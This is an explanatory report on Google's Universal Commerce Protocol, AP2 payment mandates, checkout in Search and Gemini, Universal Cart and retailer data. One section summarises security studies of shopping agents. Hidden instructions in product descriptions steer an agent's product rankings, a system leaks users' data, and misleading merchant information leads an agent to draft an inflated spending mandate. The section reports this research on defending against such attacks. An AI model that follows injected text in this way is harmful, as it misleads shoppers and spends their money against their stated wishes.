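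In the specification's example, a shopper is buying a $12.99 collection of nut butters. The shop returns an error because the buyer's email address is missing. It also returns a disclosure that the product contains tree nuts and comes from a facility that also processes peanuts, milk and soy. The agent can clear the error by supplying the address, but the disclosure has to stay on the screen beside the product.

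A platform that cannot display a disclosure in this way must send the shopper to the shop's page. A voice assistant without a screen, for example, would have to do this because it could not show an allergen symbol.

The shop decides which disclosures apply, based on the product and the shopper's location, and the platform shows what it receives. If the shop leaves out a legally required warning, nothing in the process will add it. A disclosure does not stop the purchase or prove that anyone read it, so a shop that needs the shopper to acknowledge a warning also has to request a handoff.

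### After the order

When the order goes through, the shop returns an order number and a link to the order on its own site, and it must send the shopper a confirmation email. After that, the shop's server sends the platform a message, called a webhook, whenever the order changes. UCP's *Order Capability* requires each message to contain the whole order in its current state, so a platform that misses one update will catch up with the next. Shopify's *Order webhooks* therefore tells developers to rely on the latest message and not to piece the order together from earlier ones.

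An order records what the shopper bought, how the goods will arrive and what has changed since the purchase. In one example, a shopper orders three pairs of running shoes at $30 each and two T-shirts at $20 each, and pays $153.42 with delivery and tax. The shoes arrive while the shirts are on back order. One pair is defective, and the shop refunds $30. The order's total remains $153.42 and the refund appears as a separate adjustment, so an assistant has to subtract it to tell the shopper the final cost of $123.42.

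Adjustments also cover small differences in weight. If a shopper orders two pounds of bananas and the shop packs 1.9 pounds, the shop records the actual weight and credits 8 cents.

The shop signs each message. The platform must verify the signature and also check that the order belongs to the shop that signed. Otherwise a dishonest shop could use its own valid signature to send false updates about a competitor's deliveries.

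UCP and Google's documentation use "fulfilled" differently. In a UCP example, half a pound of bananas is fulfilled once the shop has shipped it, while Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* counts only delivered items as fulfilled. A retailer that followed the UCP example when reporting to Google could make a parcel appear to have arrived while it was still in transit.

To return an order or ask for a refund, a shopper normally has to follow the order link to the shop's site. Through UCP, a shop can report that it has accepted a return or paid a refund, and an assistant can pass this on to the shopper. UCP already defines a permission that would let an agent cancel or return orders for a shopper, but the order capability has no standard request for doing either; its only operation for platforms is retrieving an order.

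## How payment is made and consent is proved

When an agent sends an order, the shop needs to know whether the payment will go through, whether the agent is who it claims to be, and whether the shopper authorised the purchase. It has to check each one separately, because a genuine agent can present a valid card and still order shoes the shopper didn't ask for. UCP uses payment handlers to take payment, signed requests to verify the agent's identity and, optionally, AP2 mandates to prove the shopper's consent.

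### How the money moves

A payment instrument is what the shopper pays with, such as a particular Visa card. A payment handler, the specification for one kind of payment, divides the work between three parties:

- The credential provider, such as Google Pay, holds the shopper's card details and usually writes the handler.
- The business chooses which handlers to accept and adds its own settings, such as its merchant number.
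- The platform follows the handler to obtain a payment credential, then passes it to the business.

The business has a contract with the credential provider. The platform only uses the provider's software and has no claim on the money. Because the provider writes the payment handler once, a new assistant does not have to agree on a payment method with every shop. When someone buys in Gemini with Google Pay, Google is both the platform and the credential provider, so the two roles are split between two Google services.

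UCP divides payment into negotiation, acquisition and completion. Its example with Google Pay runs as follows:

1. Negotiation: when the platform opens a checkout, the shop's reply lists Google Pay as a handler. The settings show that the shop takes Visa and Mastercard, and they name its payment gateway, the service through which it collects card payments.
2. Acquisition: the platform gives these settings to Google Pay, which returns an encrypted token. The shop takes no part in this step.
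3. Completion: the platform sends the shop the token, the handler's identifier, the billing address and a short description of the card ("visa", ending in 4242). The identifier tells the shop which provider's key to use, and the shop then charges the card.

A token replaces the card details. It may be an encrypted package that only the intended recipient can open, as in this example, or a network token, a substitute card number that does not work without a matching security code. The platform forwards either kind of token but cannot use it to pay.

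If the platform received real card numbers, an assistant that buys from thousands of shops would build up a store of them that thieves would want, and someone might trick its AI model into revealing them. Most platforms can also avoid the heavy demands that PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, places on systems handling raw card data if they forward only tokens. UCP recommends forwarding only tokens but does not require it. In another example in the same specification, a shop accepts a full card number with its security code.

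The shopper's bank may require its own check before it approves the payment. If so, the shop escalates the checkout as it would for any other missing step. The shopper follows a link to complete the bank's check, and the platform submits the order again.

UCP advises credential providers to make tokens expire, for instance after 15 minutes. That is enough time for a shopper who is about to pay, but an agent that waits weeks for a price to fall needs a longer-lasting permission.

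### How a shop recognises an agent

UCP recommends that shops authenticate the platforms that contact them, and it supports four methods. API keys, OAuth and mutual TLS all rely on credentials that the two companies have exchanged beforehand. The fourth method, HTTP message signatures, also works when they have exchanged none. The platform signs its messages with a private key that only it holds, and publishes the matching public key in its profile so that anyone can check the signatures.

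Suppose an agent whose profile is at `agent.example` orders a pair of shoes from a shop it has never dealt with:

1. The agent's server signs the request. The signature covers the address it is going to, the address of the agent's profile and a fingerprint of the order.
2. The shop downloads the profile and finds the public key that the signature refers to.
3. The shop checks the signature. If someone has changed the order from one pair to ten on the way, the check fails.

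The shop now knows that the request came from whoever controls the key at `agent.example`, but not whether that company is honest or whether a real shopper wants the shoes. It might therefore let the agent browse but refuse its orders until it has vetted the company.

Signatures also depend on the platform keeping its private key safe. If the key is stolen, the platform has to remove the matching public key from its profile, but a shop with a saved copy of the profile may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until it refreshes that copy.

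Visa and Mastercard also vet the agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, also uses HTTP message signatures, but Visa must approve each agent, and shops check the agent's signature against keys that Visa makes available. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, works mainly through the payment itself. Mastercard registers the agent and issues "agentic tokens", which are network tokens for purchases by that agent. Visa's protocol lets a shop recognise an agent while it is still browsing, whereas an agentic token identifies the agent when it pays. Both schemes save the shop some vetting, but the shop then relies on the card network's judgement, and an agent may need approval from each network.

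Mastercard also has a system called Verifiable Intent, which records what the shopper authorised. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a security paper about AP2, this record helps settle disputes but does not prevent a wrong purchase.

### How AP2 records the shopper's permission

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two mandates for each purchase:

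| Mandate | What it authorises | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Buying these items on these terms | The shop |
| Payment mandate | Paying this amount to this shop with this card or account | The credential provider, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network |

The split protects the shopper's privacy, because the payment companies can check the amount without seeing the items. Both mandates contain the same hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the order. A thief who steals a payment mandate for a $40 order therefore can't use it to pay for a different $40 order.

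When a UCP checkout uses AP2, the shop must also sign the items, prices and other terms each time it returns the checkout, and the platform must verify this signature before it shows the order to the shopper. The platform then sends back a checkout mandate that contains the signed order. Under UCP, the shop checks that the signature is its own and that the items and totals still match. If either side later changes the price, the other can prove it.

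The agent drafts the mandates, but the shopper approves them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that no AI model controls. There are two ways to sign:

- The shopper's digital wallet signs with a key linked to a credential from, for example, their bank.
- The platform signs with its own key after the shopper has agreed on the screen.

The second way is simpler because the shopper needs no special credential, but it gives weaker evidence because the signature proves only that the platform recorded the shopper's consent. If the shopper says they never agreed, the main evidence against them comes from a company with an interest in the dispute.

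### Buying with the shopper present or absent

A shopper who is present approves the final order. If they will be absent, they approve limits in advance in what AP2 calls an open mandate, which the agent later turns into a closed mandate for one order.

| | Shopper present | Shopper absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the shopper approves | The finished order | Limits on a future order |
| Who signs the final mandates | The shopper's wallet or the platform | The agent, with its own key |
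| What the shop checks | That the signature is valid and the order has not changed | The same, and that the order is within the limits |

The limits can cover the products and quantities, the shops, the total amount, the payment method and the dates. For repeat purchases, the shopper can also set how often the agent may buy and how much it may spend altogether. The open mandate includes the agent's public key, so another agent that copies the mandate cannot use it. If a shop cannot tell whether an order meets the limits, it can ask for the shopper's direct approval.

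AP2 also forbids an agent from approving a second order under the same permission, or mandate, unless the first has been refused. It suggests that ordinary software check each mandate before the agent signs it, and payment companies may reject duplicates, but neither safeguard is required. A faulty agent might therefore still buy the same thing twice.

AP2's documentation describes mandates for absent shoppers as a near-future feature, and merchants do not need them for checkout in AI Mode and Gemini.

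### "Buy these shoes if they fall below $80"

Suppose a shopper who takes a size 9 gives this instruction and leaves. The agent has to turn it into limits that a computer can check, but AP2's standard spending limit applies to the whole payment, including tax and delivery. If the shoes fall to $78 but the total is $88, a limit of $79.99 blocks the order, even though the shopper's condition has been met. The agent could propose a limit of $90, but the mandate would then also allow shoes at $85 from a shop that added only $5 for tax and delivery.

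Companies can define new kinds of limit, such as one on the price of a single item, but a shop must treat any limit it does not recognise as not met. A new kind of limit therefore works only at shops that support it.

The size depends on the product's identifier. In AP2's own sample, the shopper authorises a sneaker whose identifier ends in `womens_9_0`, while its title is just "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". Whether AP2 catches a wrong size depends on where the mistake happens:

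| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| The mandate allows only size 9, but the agent orders size 8 | The shop must reject the order |
| The agent puts size 8 in the mandate, and the shopper approves it | The order goes through |
| The mandate allows every size, and the agent picks size 8 | The order goes through |
| The agent orders size 9, but the shop sends size 8 | The signed order shows that the shop made the mistake |

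The second mistake is the hardest to deal with. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it intends to buy and the shopper to approve it. The shopper may notice the error if the screen shows "women's 8", but cannot if it shows only the sample's title. The first check also works only if the shop gives each size its own identifier.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key approved certain data and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the shopper read the data or that the agent understood the request. AP2's FAQ presents signed mandates as the protection against an agent that makes things up. AP2's security section is more cautious and more realistic. It assumes that nobody can fully prevent manipulation of AI models, treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on the limits to contain the damage. With those limits in place, the worst result for this shopper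 is buying a pair of shoes that doesn't fit, at a price within the limit.

### What security studies found

Most of the research concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI model will read, such as a product description. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping system with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They ran ten trials in each of three conditions:

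| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No attack | No irrelevant product came first |
| Instructions hidden in a product description | The attacker's product came first in 10 of 10 trials |
| A user asks for other people's data | The system revealed such data in 2 of 10 trials |

In six of the ten trials with hidden instructions, the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's wishes, for example about the brand. The shopper in this system still has to approve the order, so these rankings were not purchases. The experiment was also small and used one model in a system that the researchers had built themselves. Personal data leaked because the system did not check the user's identity, a failure that mandates are not designed to prevent. Even so, the rankings show that an attacker can influence the choice of product before AP2 protects the order, even if that protection works perfectly.

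Shoppers face a greater risk when they are absent, because the only safeguard is the limits they approved earlier. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2, the April 2026 release that added purchases made while the shopper is absent, and rates eight of them high in at least one type of system. No complete public AP2 service existed, so the researchers built their own test system and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight.

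In one of these attacks, a shopper asks for a camera costing no more than $50. Misleading information from the merchant and a weakened check inside the agent lead the agent to draft a mandate for up to $80. The shopper trusts the explanation and approves the mandate, and the agent later pays $80 for the same camera, with every signature valid. Aviv and colleagues propose that ordinary software compare the mandate with the shopper's stated limit and that the approval screen show the exact maximum. These changes would also help with the shoes if the screen showed the size too.

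The ratings combine a standard severity score with a score for risks specific to AI agents, and are calculated for a system with no defences. The threat behind the misleading merchant information scores 7.2, just above the 7.0 threshold for a high rating. The ratings do not measure how often such attacks would succeed against a real service.

Some weaknesses are ordinary software faults. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in AP2 version 0.2.0, based on Google's sample code. The researchers confirmed one on a running server and the others by analysing the code. They attribute three to the specification, and one of these is that it does not enforce limits on who may receive the money. AP2's documentation does require this limit to be checked when a mandate includes it, but a mandate can omit it. Companies that copy the sample code could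 copy its faults, although the study does not show that any live shop has them.

Other researchers have proposed defences. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* describes one that uses single-use codes to tie each mandate to the circumstances of its use, adding only about 3.8 milliseconds of delay. This makes a mandate harder to reuse, but the designers acknowledge that it does not stop prompt injection.

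### Who bears the loss when an agent errs

AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute but does not determine who should pay. It also does not specify how long companies must keep the mandates. According to UCP's overview, the business normally carries the financial liability for the sale as merchant of record. That does not settle whether the business can pass on the cost of an agent's mistake to the platform or the shopper.

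A shopper who paid by card can ask their bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment under the card network's rules. Common grounds are that the cardholder did not authorise the payment or that the goods were not as described. The shopper has a strong case if the agent ordered size 9 and the shop sent size 8. But if the agent ordered size 8 by mistake, the shop can use the mandate to prove that it sent what was ordered, so in this dispute the mandate protects the shop more than the shopper.

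American law probably gives the shopper little help with the wrong size either. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, including debit card payments. It limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, which it defines as transfers that someone else makes without actual authority and that don't benefit the consumer. Here the shopper did authorise the agent to buy shoes.

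The shopper may be liable even if the agent goes beyond its instructions. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. The commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples. It is unclear whether the rule also covers an AI agent or the company that runs it.

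Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 and allows disputes over goods that were not delivered as agreed. The right to dispute again helps if the shop sends the wrong size, but it is unclear whether it helps if the agent orders the wrong size. A shopper has a better claim if a criminal used a stolen key to place the order, because the shopper never authorised that purchase. The camera attack falls between these two cases, because the shopper approved the $80 limit but was misled into doing so.

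Returning a pair of shoes will usually be easier than making any of these claims. In AP2's sample, the order that the shop signs includes "30-day returns", so the shopper can prove that the shop offered them. The shopper may still have to pay the postage.

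## Buying inside Google Search and Gemini

Google's checkout in Search and Gemini is one use of UCP, with conditions that Google has added. The standard lets a business accept any payment handler and sell through any platform. To sell through Google's checkout, a retailer also needs a Merchant Center account, Google Pay and Google's approval, and so far it has to sell in the United States. Google's developer guides specify the April version of UCP, so the additions in the August release may not work in Google's checkout.

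### Three ways to finish a purchase

A shopper who finds a product on Google may be able to finish buying it in one of three ways, depending on what the retailer supports:

| | Who draws the page | Who takes the payment details | Where the shopper ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native checkout | Google | Google Pay, which gives the retailer an encrypted token | On Google's confirmation page |
| Embedded checkout | The retailer, in a frame inside Google | The retailer, or Google Pay if the retailer delegates this step | On the retailer's page, still inside Google |
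| Cart transfer | The retailer | The retailer | On the retailer's website |

Native checkout is the default. Google's *Checkout Integration* describes embedded checkout as optional and requires retailers that want it to build native checkout too. Google also reserves embedded checkout for "specific, approved merchants" with unusual branding or complicated purchases. For instance, a furniture shop might want it if its checkout page lets customers choose a delivery team and a time slot.

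In embedded checkout, the retailer can let Google handle some steps, such as choosing a saved address or card, and then hides its own fields for those steps. Google releases a payment token only after the shopper clicks or taps, so a script on the page cannot obtain one by itself. Google's *Embedded checkout* also tells retailers to remove links that lead out of the checkout, such as "Continue Shopping". The checkout frame opens as a private session without the retailer's cookies, so the retailer will probably not recognise a customer who is normally logged in.

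For a cart transfer, Google sends the chosen items to the retailer, which replies with a link to a filled cart on its own site. In an example from Google's *導入 Cart API* (2026), a Chinese-language guide for developers, the cart contains two red T-shirts at $25 each. The retailer returns an estimated total of $50, a note that it will calculate tax at checkout, and the cart's expiry time. The retailer doesn't handle payment at this stage.

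The transfer goes one way. Google fills the retailer's cart, and the shopper then deals directly with the retailer. In its *Cart API* overview, the guide for this route, Google tells retailers that cart transfer gives them opportunities to upsell, or show shoppers a more expensive product than the one they asked about, and to suggest other products.

### From a query to an order confirmation

Suppose someone in California asks AI Mode for a light suitcase for a weekend trip and buys one through native checkout. Google's *Native checkout* has an example with a $100 pair of running shoes, and the same amounts will do for a suitcase:

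1. AI Mode suggests several suitcases, with a buy button on those that qualify. The shopper picks a blue one in cabin size and clicks "Buy now".
2. The AI model hands over to a programmed Google screen and takes no part in the rest of the purchase.
3. Google opens a checkout session with the retailer. Once the retailer knows where the suitcase is going, it adds $5 for ground delivery and $8.50 for tax, which brings the total to $113.50. Express delivery costs $15 instead of $5.
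4. The shopper checks the order. The screen also shows the retailer's return policy and links to its terms of service and privacy policy.
5. The shopper clicks "Pay with GPay". Google Pay supplies the token, and the retailer charges the card through its own payment processor.
6. The retailer sends back an order number, and Google shows a "Thank You" page with a link for contacting the retailer.

The shopper can then return to the conversation, where the assistant may already know about the order.

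With a cart transfer, the shopper would leave Google after choosing the suitcase and find it in the retailer's cart. Some shoppers may get both options. *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Google mock-up of a cart with a "Buy now" button above a second button for checking out on the retailer's site. Google labels the picture as a preview, so the real layout may differ.

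Google's help page distinguishes this checkout from two older features that complete the purchase on the retailer's website: the agentic checkout of November 2025 and a checkout button on Google's listings.

### What a retailer has to do

A retailer starts with a Merchant Center account in good standing and products that Google has approved for its free listings. Native checkout then takes much more work than cart transfer. The main differences, according to Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* and Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account*, are these:

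| | Native checkout | Cart transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the retailer's server must handle | Create, update and complete a checkout | Create a cart |
| Products included | Only those the retailer opts in | All approved products, unless the retailer opts them out |
| Payment | Google Pay | No setup with Google |
| Customer support details | Required | Not required |
| Order updates to Google | Required | Not on the checklist |
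| Extra agreement with Google | UCP Program Addendum | Not on the checklist |

The retailer uses `native_commerce`, an attribute in its product data, to control which products take part. For each product, `checkout_eligibility` is off by default and `cart_eligibility` is on by default, and the retailer can change either setting. A retailer that adds the cart capability to its profile and changes nothing else therefore makes its whole approved catalogue available for cart transfer, but none of it for native checkout.

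Google does not allow native checkout for some products at all. They include:

- subscriptions and pre-orders
- used, refurbished and final-sale goods
- goods that the buyer personalises, for example with an engraving
- goods sold with installation or a warranty contract
- alcohol, tobacco, medicines and weapons
- services, rentals and virtual items.

Used and personalised goods don't qualify for the checkout. This is awkward for Etsy, one of the first two merchants in it, because vintage goods count as used and many Etsy sellers personalise what they make.

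Errors in the product data can also remove the button. For example, if a suitcase comes in three sizes and the retailer's data doesn't distinguish them properly, Google may suppress checkout for it. Google also recommends sending price and stock changes immediately, so the price in the listing matches the price at checkout.

Google (2026) requires retailers to have a Google Pay merchant ID and a payment processor that supports Google Pay, but they do not need a Google Pay button on their own sites. According to Google, the checkout currently uses the ordinary card numbers that shoppers have saved in Google Wallet, and other forms of payment may follow. In May, Google announced that Google Pay would also offer instalments through Affirm and Klarna.

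Google asks retailers that process payments directly, without a payment company, to upload documents showing that they comply with PCI DSS. This goes beyond UCP, which describes its checkout as a way for businesses to accept cards without having to comply.

### How Google selects retailers

When Rijo described the process in October, a retailer had to build the integration, then fill in an interest form and wait for Google to select it. Google's *UCP Integration Interest Form* limited the programme to retailers that shipped from the United States and had an American bank account. They also had to promise to start work within 30 days of selection, and could lose early access if they made no progress.

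Selected retailers use the integration hub, a section of Merchant Center, to test their systems with simulated purchases, choose between native checkout and cart transfer, and give Google the address of their profile. Google checks that the capabilities in the profile match the retailer's choices. The retailer then works through a checklist with its live systems, and Google's support team reviews the result before the integration goes live.

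Retailers that use another company's shop software have to ask that company about its plans. Google has not said how many retailers it has admitted, according to Rijo.

A retailer can leave by removing the UCP add-on in Merchant Center. Google warns that this ends the retailer's "ability to show and buy products in agentic shopping experiences". The word "show" suggests that the retailer may lose visibility as well as the buy button, but Google does not say whether the retailer's ordinary listings would also disappear from AI Mode.

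### The rollout in 2026

The main steps, some of them only announcements, were:

| Date | Step | Retailers named |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Google announces the checkout | Walmart, Target, Wayfair, Etsy, Shopify |
| 11 February | First purchases in AI Mode and Gemini | Etsy, Wayfair |
| 24 March | Gap announces direct purchases in Gemini | Gap |
| 19 and 20 May | Google announces Universal Cart, hotel booking and food delivery | Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair, Fenty, Steve Madden |
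| By 18 June | Target tells shoppers they can buy in Search and Gemini | Target |
| Mid-September | Cart transfer reaches the integration hub | None |
| Early October | Google begins a gradual American rollout of the hub | None |
| 15 October | Universal Cart launches in the United States | Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair, many Shopify merchants |
| By 1 November | Product panels in Google Search have cart and buy buttons | None |

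In May, Google announced that it was extending UCP beyond shops. Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) said people would be able to book hotels in AI Mode and order food from a conversation in Google Maps "in the coming months". In August, Google's developer site had waiting lists for hotel and food businesses, so Google was still recruiting partners for these services.

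Cart transfer is simpler than native checkout but came later. Southern (2026), in *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site*, reported on 16 September that Google was adding it to the hub, along with tools for testing a checkout. At that time only pilot merchants in the United States could see the hub, according to Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center*. Cart transfer let retailers sell through Google's AI shopping without Google running the payment page, which suits companies such as Walmart that prefer shoppers to pay on their own site.

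The buttons in product panels, the boxes of details that Google shows about individual products, brought the checkout closer to ordinary searches. Rijo (2026), in *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons*, found that the link to the retailer's own site still came first.

### How Universal Cart works

Google's Universal Cart keeps products from different shops in one list. In *An intelligent new shopping cart*, Ganapathy (2026) announced its US launch in Search and the Gemini app. In Google's example, a shopper saves a Steve Madden handbag in AI Mode and later adds a Quince sweater and an Ulta Beauty lip gloss in Gemini. All three are in the cart when the shopper comes back.

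While products are in the cart, Google tracks their prices and stock using its Shopping Graph, a catalogue of more than 60 billion product listings, and notifies the shopper when something becomes cheaper or available again. The cart also uses Google Wallet to suggest which payment card to use, such as one with better rewards, and it displays discount codes. In one example Rijo reported, a code cut the price of a $70 case by 15%, to $59.50.

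Retailers, not Google, sell the products in Google's cart. Shoppers order them by paying with Google Pay inside the cart, which some shops allow, or by transferring the items to the retailer's site. Each UCP checkout session belongs to a single business, so the handbag, sweater and lip gloss become three orders with three retailers. Google could in principle put several sessions behind one button, but each retailer would still charge for its own goods and delivery, send its own confirmation and handle its own returns.

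| Stage | Who has the record | What the retailer knows |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper saves the handbag | Google | Nothing |
| The shopper clicks "Checkout on Google" | The retailer opens a checkout session | The item and the rough location |
| The shopper transfers the handbag instead | The retailer creates a cart on its site | The item, and whatever the shopper does there |
| The shopper pays | The retailer has the order | The buyer's name, address and contact details |

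Google contacts the retailer only when the shopper checks out or transfers the items, so the retailer cannot see saved products, as Rijo noted in November. A retailer that normally emails customers about abandoned carts cannot do so here. Unless Google tells it, the retailer also cannot know, for example, that 500 people are waiting for the price of a suitcase to fall.

Google listed the participating retailers without saying which accept payment in the cart and which accept only transfers, according to *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026). Walmart's inclusion therefore does not show that it had changed its mind about letting people pay inside an assistant. Google also didn't say what, if anything, retailers pay to take part.

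Loyalty schemes are another gap, because retailers need identity linking, which connects a shopper's account at the shop to Google, to recognise members. Google's hub still listed this feature as "coming soon" in early December. Until it arrives, shoppers who want to use points or member prices may do better to transfer the cart to the retailer's site and log in there.

### What is missing, and where

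Google announced in *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (May 2026) that the cart would reach American Search and Gemini "this summer", with YouTube and Gmail to follow. It launched in mid-October, only in Search and Gemini. Google did not mention YouTube or Gmail that day, so it is unclear whether it has delayed or dropped them. Southern reported a beta for YouTube ads in September, but buying from an ad is different from having a cart that works across YouTube.

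The launch description also left out the compatibility checks that Google had promised in May. Someone building a computer with parts from several shops was supposed to get a warning if two parts did not fit together.

Google's plans for other countries have slipped too:

| Place | Google's plan in May | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Universal Cart in the summer | Launched on 15 October |
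| Canada and Australia | Checkout "in the coming months" | Integration hub due early in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Checkout after Canada and Australia | Not in the hub's schedule |
| European Union | Not mentioned | Not in the hub's schedule |

The dates for Canada and Australia are for the hub, which retailers use to prepare, so shoppers there may have to wait longer. In June, Google's *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center* still said the hub would reach both countries within months. Google has not explained the delay. It has done some of the technical work, since its native checkout guide covers Canadian federal and provincial taxes and the tax-inclusive prices normal in Australia.

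Google has not said why the European Union is absent either. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) links the absence to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. In July, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under this law, including €460 million for favouring its own services in search results for shopping, hotels, transport and sports. The Commission could object to a Google cart inside Google's search results for the same reason.

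The explanation is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. The timing weakens it, because Google published its list of countries in May, two months before the fine. Google may have anticipated the decision, as the Commission had been investigating since 2024. However, the list also leaves out most countries outside the EU, and companies often launch in English-speaking markets first.

### Usage and holiday sales

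Google does not appear to have published figures for orders through its checkout or for people using Universal Cart, even though it launched the cart just before the holiday season. Its 30 November review, *What this year's Black Friday trends say about how people shop* (Rose, 2026), covers how shoppers used AI to research and compare products and find gifts, all of which people can do without buying anything on Google.

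The large numbers in Google's announcements don't show how many shoppers click "Pay with GPay". The 60 billion listings in the Shopping Graph are offers Google can display, and most of them may have no buy button. Google also says people shop across its services more than a billion times a day, but that figure covers shopping activity in general.

Google collects more useful data. The integration hub's Analytics tab lets each retailer follow its own shoppers through the checkout and track its sales there.

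## What a retailer keeps as merchant of record

The merchant of record is the legal seller of an order. When someone buys a suitcase in Gemini for $113.50, their contract is with the luggage shop, not Google. The shop charges the card, owes the $8.50 in sales tax and must handle the complaint if a wheel breaks. In UCP's definition, the merchant of record retains "financial liability and ownership of the transaction".

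Google's *Shopify Merchant Addendum*, a contract for Shopify merchants in its programme, makes the merchant the "seller of record" and frees Google from responsibility for payment processing, customer service and problems with orders. Under YouTube's more detailed terms for its own shopping features, the merchant alone handles delivery, returns, refunds, fraud and disputes, and pays the taxes.

The clause in Google's contract applies only "as between the parties", so it does not bind a court or a tax office. Many US states, for instance, require online marketplaces to collect sales tax for their sellers, whatever the marketplace and seller have agreed. In Google's native checkout, the retailer calculates the tax.

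A retailer can be the merchant of record without owning the customer relationship, which includes the visit to the shop's website, the record of what the customer looked at, their account, the chance to show them adverts, and their next purchase. A market trader who sells a scarf to a passing tourist is the merchant of record, but doesn't know who the tourist is or how to reach them again.

### Google's argument that retailers keep their customers

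Google tells retailers that they will "keep all of your customer data and relationships", as Google's developer site puts it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The retailer remains the merchant of record.
2. The retailer keeps its own business logic, such as its rules for prices, discounts and delivery.
3. The retailer receives the data about each order.
4. Therefore, the retailer keeps its customers.

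The retailer remains the merchant of record, but that role mostly gives it duties. Some of these duties bring the retailer into contact with the buyer, since it has to send the confirmation email and handle any return.

The shop sets the totals at checkout, and Google has to display them, but the shop has less control over what comes before. On its own site, a shop decides which suitcase appears first and what appears next to it, while in AI Mode Google decides. Jeremy Goldman, an analyst at eMarketer, told Digiday that brands selling inside Google "lose control over UX [user experience], merchandising, and post-purchase engagement." He is right about merchandising but overstates the loss after the purchase, because the shop has the buyer's email address. Handa and Gupta point to embedded checkout as a way to keep a customised experience, but it starts only after the shopper has chosen a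 product, and Google reserves it for approved merchants.

The third premise, that the retailer keeps "all of your customer data", is true only of order data, which is much less. Google knows what the shopper asked and which products they rejected. The retailer also shares the order data. Bohme, a clothing retailer, tells customers in its *Terms Of Service* that when they buy through an AI partner such as Google, Bohme, Shopify and the partner each process their data as an "independent data controller". This means each company decides how to use the data under its own privacy policy. Google also requires retailers that use native checkout to send it order updates.

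As merchant of record, a retailer keeps the order and a way to contact the buyer, but that doesn't mean it also keeps the shopper's visit to its site, the browsing data or the next purchase.

### What the retailer sees in each kind of checkout

| | Native checkout | Embedded checkout | Cart transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the shopper starts | The items, city, state and postcode | The items, then what the shopper does on its checkout page | The items and quantities |
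| When the shopper pays | Name, email address, phone number and street address | The same details, some of them from Google if the retailer delegates those steps | Whatever its own checkout asks for |
| Cookies and login | None | Probably no existing login | Its own, as for any visitor |
| Chance to show other products | Only after the order, for example by email | Very little | As much as on any visit |

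UCP would let Google send details about the buyer with a cart for "personalized estimates" (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026), but Google's sample request lists only the items.

Retailers may also learn more about which adverts work. In May, UCP's technical council added a field for campaign names and click identifiers, including those of Google, Facebook and TikTok (Fisher, *The UCP Technical Council Just Shipped Attribution into Core*). The field can link a sale to an advert, but not to the other products the shopper considered. Google's guides still use the April version of UCP, so retailers selling through Google may have to wait for the new field.

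Having a buyer's email address also doesn't mean the buyer has agreed to receive marketing. UCP has an optional extension for this agreement. The April version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) has yes-or-no fields for marketing, analytics, stored preferences and the sale of data. The August version also records whether an answer is the shop's default or the shopper's own choice.

Under the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Buyer Consent Extension*, the platform decides which consent choices to show and when, but must use the shop's wording. In Google's sample request, the buyer's details include a name, email address and phone number but no consent field. A shop could therefore complete the sale without finding out whether the buyer wants its newsletter.

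### Who can remind a shopper about an abandoned cart

Online shops often email people who fill a cart and leave without paying. With the suitcase, it depends on where the shopper stops:

| Where the shopper stops | What the retailer has | Who could send a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| After saving the suitcase in Google's cart | Nothing | Google |
| After clicking "Buy now" and seeing the $113.50 total | The item and a rough location | Google |
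| After clicking "Pay with GPay", because the payment fails | Name, email address, phone number and street address | Google and the retailer |
| On the retailer's site, after a cart transfer | The item and a record of the visit | Google, and the retailer if it recognises the shopper |

Google's documentation is inconsistent about the first row. According to one Chinese-language version of its cart guide, Google contacts the retailer when the shopper first clicks "Add to cart". According to another, *购物车 API 实现*, and the English testing instructions, this happens only at the transfer, which is probably how it works. Even if Google did contact the retailer at the first click, the retailer would learn only that somebody had saved a suitcase.

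The retailer can still learn from shoppers who leave at the $113.50 total, although it can't write to them. If many sessions end when the delivery charge appears, the charge may be too high.

When a payment fails, the retailer has the shopper's email address but may not be free to use it for every purpose. American law allows marketing emails without prior consent if the recipient can opt out, but Google's contract with Shopify merchants puts personal information under separate data protection terms. An email telling the shopper that the payment failed is probably safer than one offering 10% off.

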